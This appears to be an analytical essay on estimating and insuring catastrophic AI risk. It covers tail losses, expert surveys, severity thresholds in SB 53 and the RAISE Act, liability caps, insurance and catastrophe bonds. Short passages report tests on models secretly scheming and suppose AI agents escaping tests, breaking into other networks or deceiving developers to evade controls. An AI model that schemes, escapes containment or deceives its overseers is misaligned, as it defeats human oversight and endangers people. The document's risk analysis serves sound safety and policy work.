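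Giving each scenario a finite loss doesn't solve the problem either, because the list as a whole can still have a heavy tail. Suppose the writers begin with a disaster that kills 1,000 people once a century. Each further scenario kills ten times as many people and is five times rarer, as in a power law with α = 0.7. The first scenario adds 10 deaths a year, the second adds 20 and the third adds 40. If the writers stop at a million deaths, the total is about 150 deaths a year. If they continue to a billion, it is about 1,250. The estimate therefore depends on the largest disaster they include, which acts as an unstated cap on losses.

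Theory offers only weak evidence about whether AI losses have such a tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system that causes no loss until a variable, such as its computing resources, crosses a threshold and the system jumps to a dangerous state. Perrier concludes that large losses then follow something like a Pareto distribution.

The equations combine two cases that need different assumptions. If the loss grows as (c − c₀)^q, it has a power-law tail only if c has one. If the loss is instead proportional to (c − c₀)^(−q), it is greatest just past the threshold, and its tail exponent is 1/q for almost any smooth distribution of c. But it is hard to see why barely crossing a threshold would do more damage than going far beyond it. The model shows how a heavy tail could arise but contains no data on whether one does.

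### Adapting PRA and modelling misuse

Rasmussen's team could estimate how often a reactor's safety systems fail because it had failure rates for their pumps and valves. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why this is much harder for AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Further training can change its behaviour, and an advanced system may fail in ways that its designers never included in an event tree.

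Their version of PRA starts from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then place each risk's likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example ones that span a factor of ten, instead of choosing precise numbers. Software combines the results into a report card.

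Estimating probability and severity in bands avoids the false precision of single figures, but multiplying the bands compounds the uncertainty. If a disaster has a yearly probability between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and would kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people, the expected loss is between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year. A report card with 50 such risks would give a total between 5 and 500 deaths a year. If the top severity band had no upper limit, the expected loss would have no upper limit either.

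Many published risk estimates for AI stop at the system's score on a test of dangerous skills. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that such a score is only one input to a risk estimate. A full risk model also needs to cover who would misuse the AI, what they would attack and how much damage would follow. Public risk models usually concentrate on one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

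The following cybercrime model uses invented numbers to show how its inputs are combined. Experts first see the AI's score on a hacking test. Each expert separately estimates how often criminals with access to the AI would succeed, then reads the others' reasons and may revise the estimate. The analyst gets the other inputs from police and insurance records.

| Input | Central estimate | 90 per cent range |
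|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups with access to the AI | 50 | 17–150 |
| Attacks per group each year | 4 | 1.3–12 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 8 per cent | 2.7–24 per cent |
| Loss from a successful attack | $10 million | $3.3 million–$30 million |

Multiplying the central estimates gives $160 million a year. If the success rate without the AI were 5 per cent, the total would be $100 million, so the AI would add $60 million. Only the increase in the success rate depends on the hacking test.

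The total is much less certain than any single input. If each input follows a lognormal distribution and the errors are independent, the 90 per cent range for the total runs from $18 million to $1.4 billion. The mean is about $390 million, well above the central estimate, because combinations of high inputs raise the average more than combinations of low inputs reduce it. If the errors all go in the same direction, the range widens to between $2 million and $13 billion. Touzet and colleagues say that published models tend to leave out such dependencies, and recommend statistical tools that can represent them.

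Even the wider range assumes that the loss from a single attack follows a lognormal distribution. If it instead follows a power law with the published estimates of α for cyber losses, 0.6 to 0.7, the mean would be infinite without a cap. The model would still be useful for comparing safeguards that reduce the number of successful attacks, since halving that number halves the expected loss whatever the cap is, but it would be much less useful for estimating the expected loss in dollars.

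### Two expert surveys

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see how the others answered and can then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided the probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, considering ten areas of harm such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy.

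A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the same scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. If governments and companies added no further AI-specific safeguards, the average probability of such an outcome by 2030 was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, it stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24.

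These figures are high, but they are hard to convert into an expected loss. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage counts as catastrophic, yet at $10 million a life, $100 billion is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths. The intangible harms have no agreed value. The categories also overlap, since one AI-assisted cyberattack could count as a weapon, a security failure and a dangerous capability. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent, but it would be only 10 per cent if all 18 described the same event.

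An average can also hide disagreement. If 90 of 100 experts say 2 per cent and the other ten say 82 per cent, the mean is 10 per cent, although none of them gave that figure.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. They most often expected it to result from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

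Multiplying the experts' 62 per cent by one in four gives roughly a 16 per cent chance by 2031. MIT's experts gave at least 10 per cent to each of 18 risks by 2030, and most of those estimates were for a worse outcome. Part of the gap may come from intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counted, and part from comparing means with medians. The two studies also asked different people, and people who work on AI risk may worry about it more than others do.

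The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe related to AI that would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The forecasters answered separately for slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The median experts' answers were:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
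|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Rapid | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

### From the chance of a catastrophe to an expected loss

The probability that losses exceed a threshold is one point on an exceedance curve, but calculating the expected loss requires the area under the whole curve. If events above the panel's lower threshold happen at a constant rate from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, a 62 per cent chance of at least one implies about 0.04 events a year, or one every 25 years. Suppose also that each event kills at least 50 people, that death tolls follow a Pareto distribution, and that any toll above 8 billion counts as 8 billion.

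| Tail exponent α | Mean deaths per event | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 6 |
| 1 | 990 | 39 |
| 0.7 | 48,000 | 1,900 |

All three rows are consistent with the experts' 62 per cent. They differ by a factor of more than 300 because the survey question doesn't distinguish between an event that kills 50 people and one that kills 5 million. The Delphi figures have the same limitation, since the catastrophic category has no upper limit.

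The panel's question about 10 per cent of humanity, or 800 million of 8 billion people, provides a second point, which sets limits on expected deaths. With slow progress, a 1 per cent chance of at least 800 million deaths by 2050 contributes at least 8 million expected deaths. The upper limit, counting only the largest event, is about 570 million. It assumes that every event above 800 million deaths kills everyone and every smaller one kills just under 800 million. With rapid progress, the limits are 40 million and about 860 million.

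These limits are rough because both are calculated with the 62 per cent figure, which the experts gave without assuming slow or rapid progress, and because medians are treated as if they were one person's beliefs. The lower limit also depends entirely on a forecast that can't be checked against any record. If the experts had said 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, that limit would have been 800,000 instead of 8 million.

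A power law through the two answers would have an α of only 0.2 to 0.3, lower than any of the estimates for wars, epidemics or nuclear accidents. One explanation is that the forecasters see a catastrophe on that scale as a separate kind of event, like the "dragon kings" among nuclear accidents, rather than a larger version of a failed power grid. If so, a record of smaller AI accidents would be of little help in estimating the largest losses.

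### Rare behaviour and near misses

Developers can measure part of the frequency directly by testing how often a model misbehaves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced the rate of scheming (secretly pursuing a different goal) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A rate just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly 10,000 episodes in a million similar tasks.

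Tests that find no failures are also limited by their size. By the rule of three, 10,000 tasks without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, which is consistent with up to 300,000 failures in a billion tasks. Developers can't run billions of tests before every release, so statisticians have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller ones.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prompt will produce a dangerous response, instead of only recording whether it did. It then studies how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. For example, the largest might be one in a million among 1,000 prompts, one in 100,000 among 10,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 100,000 prompts. If that pattern continued, the worst of 10 million prompts would have a one-in-100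 chance of producing the response. Extreme value theory applies the same idea to floods. The paper's forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as had been tested.

The method assumes that prompts in real use resemble those in the test, but someone trying to cause harm will search for the worst prompt rather than pick one at random. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that a frontier system's capabilities depend on the prompts, the tools people connect to it and the other systems it interacts with. A new tool can therefore make an old failure rate obsolete. Even an accurate rate measures only how often the system gives dangerous responses, not how many people would act on them, how many would succeed or how much damage they would do.

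The record of disasters adds very little so far. The forecasters evidently thought that no AI event had passed the threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion by June 2026, since otherwise they would have answered 100 per cent. If there was no such event in the roughly three and a half years between the release of ChatGPT and that date, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.86 events a year, more than 20 times the rate that the experts' answer implies.

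Analysts can learn more from smaller incidents. If an AI agent escapes from a test and enters another organisation's computers without doing serious damage, they can treat it as a near miss, as they do with reactor precursors. Suppose 20 such break-ins happened in 2026, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The estimate would be 0.02 disasters a year. It would rise to 0.2 if people used ten times as many agents the next year and each was equally likely to break in. Because the yearly rate depends on how much people use agents, the rate per task is more useful.

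A hundred copies of one agent that join the same attack count as one event, because they share a cause. Tests that a developer runs with an agent's safeguards switched off may greatly overstate how often the public version breaks in.

Near misses are strong evidence that a kind of failure can happen and some evidence of how often, but poor evidence of how severe it could be. A break-in that costs $1 million shows that an agent can get into a company's network, but not whether the same agent could shut down a power grid or how many people would die if it did. The one-in-1,000 figure in the example comes from the analyst's judgement about those later steps, and the analyst cannot use the 20 incidents to check it.

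Unlike catastrophic harm from frontier AI, ordinary cybercrime has a record of losses. Americans reported $10.3 billion in losses to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is a reasonable estimate of the extra annual harm from rapid progress, and each year's reports will help to test the predictions. But the estimate covers only losses that victims report, and it doesn't account for a single attack far larger than any in the record.

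### When extinction makes the severity "infinite"

Some safety engineers see a more basic problem with calculating AI risk as probability times severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". The expected loss would then be infinite too, and no benefit could justify the release.

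Their answer is a principle from British safety regulation, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement, and may then accept the remaining risk.

This principle is sensible, but it only works after someone has put a finite value on the loss. An infinite loss would justify any finite cost, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example, so no safeguard would ever be grossly disproportionate.

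The expected loss is finite if we count only people now alive, as Jones does. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, so a safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $40 billion. The company should clearly adopt the safeguard if it cost $1 billion, but could reasonably refuse if it cost $10 trillion, 250 times its value. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives as well would make the expected loss far larger, but still finite.

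Defenders of infinite severity could reply that they mean it as a priority, not a number. On this view, a developer should choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction and consider other harms only to break a tie. That rule can rank the options, which infinite expected losses cannot do. However, it would require the developer to accept any number of ordinary deaths to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 10³⁰. It also doesn't always favour caution, because a developer might argue that a new model would make extinction less likely overall by helping to prevent an engineered pandemic.

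Carpenter and colleagues also reject the infinite figure. They warn that an infinite or enormous loss assigned to a single imagined scenario might outweigh every benefit of AI. They think anyone who considers the worst possible scenario should also consider how people would probably respond to it. A good response could make extinction much less likely, though it wouldn't change how bad extinction would be.

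## Severity thresholds, liability and insurance for frontier AI

Lawmakers, developers and insurers have to make decisions about frontier AI now, and most do so without an estimate of expected loss. Laws and company policies usually define a catastrophe as an event that exceeds some number of deaths or amount of damage. Liability rules and insurance contracts limit how much a company or an insurer has to pay. These thresholds and limits are set without estimating how large the worst losses could be, which leaves someone else exposed to those losses.

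### Where laws and developers draw the line

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one such incident. The model must also do one of three things:

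- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its casualty threshold at 100 people instead of 50 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amended text copies California's definition almost word for word (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Under both laws, a fall in share value does not count as damage. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

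Some developers have set their own severity thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" for anything that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much lower threshold from xAI and notes that Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

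| Document | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, first version | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| xAI | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

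If the casualty and dollar figures in each threshold describe equally bad events, California's threshold implies a value of $20 million per casualty, xAI's implies $10 million per death, and OpenAI's implies around $100 million. These are probably round numbers rather than deliberate valuations. The difference between the thresholds still matters, because an incident that did $5 billion of damage would be a catastrophe under California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's "severe harm". OpenAI says that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how its practices fit SB 53 and the European rules. This document covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", a phrase that combines California's wording with OpenAI's own term.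 OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation.

Neither California nor New York sets a maximum probability for a catastrophe. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their own thresholds, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California will publish anonymous totals of these incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Those reports could begin to provide the missing data on frequencies, but they will leave out many events because an incident mostly has to involve death, injury or the harm from an actual catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the break-in might not qualify unless the agent had deceived its developer to get round the controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

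California's Department of Technology must also review some of the law's definitions each year. In AGORA's copy of the law, these include "frontier model" and "frontier developer" but not "catastrophic risk", so the severity threshold can stay the same while other definitions change.

The European Union comes closest to asking for an expected loss. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, under which developers agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or just call the risk "moderate" or "critical". They then compare the result with limits they have set themselves, allowing a safety margin for flawed tests and failed safeguards, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points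 out that developers have to set these limits in advance, so they can't adjust them to suit a particular release. This constrains a developer that wants to release a model quickly, but developers can still choose lax limits at the start.

### Equal chances and unequal losses

Suppose that two AI systems each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing an incident that kills more than 50 people, which is California's threshold. The first controls chemical plants, and the incident would kill 100 people. The second helps biologists, and a terrorist could use it to start an outbreak that would kill 10,000. The first system causes 0.1 expected deaths a year and the second causes 10. If the outbreak killed 10 million people instead, the second figure would be 10,000, but the chance of crossing the threshold would still be 0.1 per cent.

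Measures that make a disaster smaller may also leave the chance of crossing the line unchanged. A vaccine stockpile that reduced the outbreak's toll from 10,000 to 100, for example, would prevent 99 per cent of the expected deaths, but the outbreak would still cross the line. Because the laws count only single incidents, a model could also contribute to 1,000 separate accidents that each killed ten people without crossing the line.

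Some of this is worth accepting because a regulator can discuss the chance of crossing a threshold without first agreeing on how bad the worst possible disaster could be. Several thresholds, for instance at 50, 5,000 and 500,000 deaths, would keep that advantage and distinguish the two systems. The highest band would still have no upper limit, so a disaster that killed a million people and one that killed everyone would count equally.

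### Capability thresholds as stand-ins

Most developers don't base their decisions on the chance of crossing a severity line either. They use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Other industries have used such limits for decades. American aviation guidance requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

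Koessler and colleagues preferred risk thresholds in principle but thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model. They recommended that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths by more than one in 10,000. Analysts think that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. The combined chance is then about one in 10,000, so a model may at most double each group's chance, and the capability threshold is the level of skill that would double it. If there are really 100 groups, the combined chance without AI is one in 1,000, and the model may raise each group's chance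 by only 10 per cent. Testers also have to substitute easier tasks, because no trial can measure a success rate of one in 100,000.

The main advantage of starting from a risk threshold is that it makes these assumptions visible. It also discourages a company from waiting to see the estimate before deciding what risk is acceptable, and it lets the company replace a safeguard when a better one becomes available. However, Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how far a model's benefits can justify its risks.

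At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, later scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. No developer stated its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI received 10 per cent on that criterion because it quantified severe harm but did not say what probability of that harm it would accept. The developers also set no measurable standard for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

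The low scores partly reflect the choice of standard. The reviewers describe their criteria as aspirational, and they scored only what the frameworks promise, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. They assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Requiring companies to multiply severity by probability is also questionable when severity has no clear upper bound, because a company could comply by assuming a low maximum loss. A list of acceptable probabilities for several sizes of disaster would be more informative, but the reviewers found no developer that stated even one such probability.

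### How Price-Anderson divides a nuclear loss

A severity threshold helps determine which risks a developer must manage, but it doesn't provide compensation for victims. New York's law creates no right for victims to sue, and its fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Compensation therefore depends on ordinary liability law and on whether the developer can pay. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for all the harm it might do. Such a company has too little reason to prevent the largest losses, since it would go bankrupt whether a disaster caused $10 billion or $10 trillion in damage.

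In the 1950s, American reactor makers refused to build without protection from unlimited claims, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the total, $560 million. The cap was 8 per cent of the highest damage estimate in that year's Brookhaven report on reactor accidents.

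Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every large reactor's owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. The owners pay in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor, so the pool could take more than six years to fill. They owe nothing above the limit, and the act commits Congress only to consider what else is needed to compensate the public.

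The pool makes compensation easier to claim, because victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault and operators give up several of their usual legal defences after a serious release. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island without drawing on the second layer. The pool also gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. But every reactor owes the same maximum contribution, however safe it is, so the pool doesn't directly reward careful operators.

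A liability cap changes who bears the loss but does not reduce it. Suppose that accidents costing at least $20 million follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7, which is within the range of published estimates, and that no accident can cost more than $1 trillion. The $16 billion pool would then cover the full cost of about 99 accidents in 100. But the average accident would cost $1.67 billion, of which operators and their insurers would pay only about $450 million. Victims and taxpayers would bear the remaining 73 per cent. If the largest possible accident cost $10 trillion, their share would rise to 87 per cent, while the expected payment by operators and insurers would stay the same.

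Estimates of the subsidy therefore vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell calculated in 1990 that the cap was worth about $22 million per reactor-year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the calculation and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. A large company could pay for many losses above the cap. But no company could pay a trillion dollars, so defenders of the act can reply that unlimited liability would be partly fictional.

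### Copying the nuclear model for AI

Cristian Trout proposed a similar arrangement in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers alone would be liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses, even if nobody proved negligence. Their liability would have a limit, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout expects the insurers to study the causes of accidents, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, as he argues nuclear insurers have done.

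The nuclear analogy is weakest for the pool. If five developers had to provide $16 billion between them, each would owe more than $3 billion, and one widely shared flaw could cause accidents at several of them at once. A reactor also stays on one site under one operator, whereas thousands of businesses can adapt the same AI model and connect it to their own equipment. Making only the developer liable reduces the incentive for businesses such as hospitals and banks to use the model carefully. However, there are also reasons to hold the developer liable, since it usually knows most about the model's dangers and victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular business.

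It is also uncertain how much insurance would improve safety. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. Raising prices, excluding a risk from coverage or limiting payments may be cheaper for an insurer than investigating how to prevent the loss.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Many ordinary business policies never mentioned AI, which left it unclear whether they covered the harm it caused. Some insurers have started to remove that ambiguity by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, intended for policies such as directors' and professional liability. In November 2025 the *Financial Times*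 reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $10 million of cover, and each has a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI failure that leads to a claim for the full amount. The expected claims are $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about $31 million, and an insurer with $500 million can be confident of paying. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the expected claims are still $100 million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that claims will total $10 billion.

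Excluding catastrophic AI losses from a policy protects the insurer's other customers, who would lose their cover if the insurer went bankrupt. It also passes the losses to businesses that may not realise they are uninsured, and to the people those businesses harm. Ordinary property policies have excluded nuclear accidents for decades for similar reasons, but the government had arranged a separate insurance pool for those.

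Some insurers, by contrast, have begun to cover AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than expected, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents that pass its audits. Early in 2026 the voice-technology company ElevenLabs announced that it had this cover. These policies can produce useful records of small failures. But $50 million is a twentieth of California's threshold for property damage, and because payouts are capped at that amount, the insurer does not have to estimate how bad a catastrophe could be.

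Even frontier AI developers have limited insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another of the newspaper's sources disputed that figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large claims.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors as well as insurers. Investors put money into a trust and receive interest. If a defined event happens, they lose some or all of their money to the bond's sponsor. Otherwise, they get it back. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil suggest in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that AI developers should sponsor such bonds, with safer developers paying less interest.

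When the payout is fixed, investors need only the probability of the event to calculate their expected loss. A $500 million bond with a 1 per cent chance of paying out has an expected loss of $5 million a year, whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $10 trillion. This makes it possible to price the bond, but the price doesn't reflect the size of the disaster. The price also includes the extra interest investors demand for taking the risk, so the probability can't be read directly from it.

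A fixed payout can fail to trigger after serious damage, or cover only a small part of the loss. Both happened with the $150 million hurricane bond that the World Bank arranged for Jamaica in 2024, which paid out depending on a storm's path and air pressure. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage that July, but its pressure was not low enough, so the bond paid nothing. Hurricane Melissa triggered the full payout in October 2025, but the damage was about $8.8 billion, nearly 60 times as much. The money did arrive quickly, which was valuable in an emergency, and Jamaica had other sources of funds. AI has no measurement as simple as air pressure. If payment depended on deaths, investigators would have to decide whether a model had contributed enough to them, which could take years.

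A payout to the developer could also weaken its incentive to be careful, so it would be better to reserve the money for victims. Bond prices cannot reflect the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the payout or bear the loss.

### Government backstops and punitive damages

A government can promise to pay losses that exceed private cover. Under the American terrorism insurance programme, an insurer first bears losses equal to 20 per cent of its annual premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government then pays 80 per cent of the rest. The programme applies only to the first $100 billion of losses each year, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any losses above that. A similar programme for AI could keep insurance available, but if the government charged nothing for it, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest developers.

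In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that developers pay for this protection. The state would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers' own staff, with a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. The fees would give developers a reason to reduce the risk before any disaster happened. But a fair fee equals the expected loss, so it depends on a probability that experts may misjudge even when they answer honestly. For a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion a year if the yearly chance were one in 10,000, and $10 billion if it were one in 1,000.

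Weil's earlier *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have courts collect the money after smaller accidents. A developer that destroyed civilisation could never pay for it, so a court would add punitive damages when the same kind of carelessness caused a loss the developer could pay for. If the chance of a payable accident is q, and the chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with a loss of H is p, the extra damages would be

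pH / q

On average, the developer would then pay pH for the catastrophe it risked, on top of compensation for the smaller accident.

If q is 1 per cent, the payable accident costs $100 million, and there is a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, then at $10 million a life the harm H is $10 trillion and the expected harm pH is $100 million. Dividing pH by q gives punitive damages of $10 billion. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent near misses, without requiring a government agency to approve each model.

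The punitive award would also be a hundred times the ordinary compensation. The US Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, so the proposal would probably need new legislation or a change in that doctrine. The method also fails if the catastrophe happens before any smaller accident, or if the most dangerous kinds of carelessness never cause small accidents. The court would also need a figure for H. If the disaster could kill 100 million people instead of one million, the formula would give $1 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any developer. A jury would have no record of such disasters to help it choose between the two estimates.
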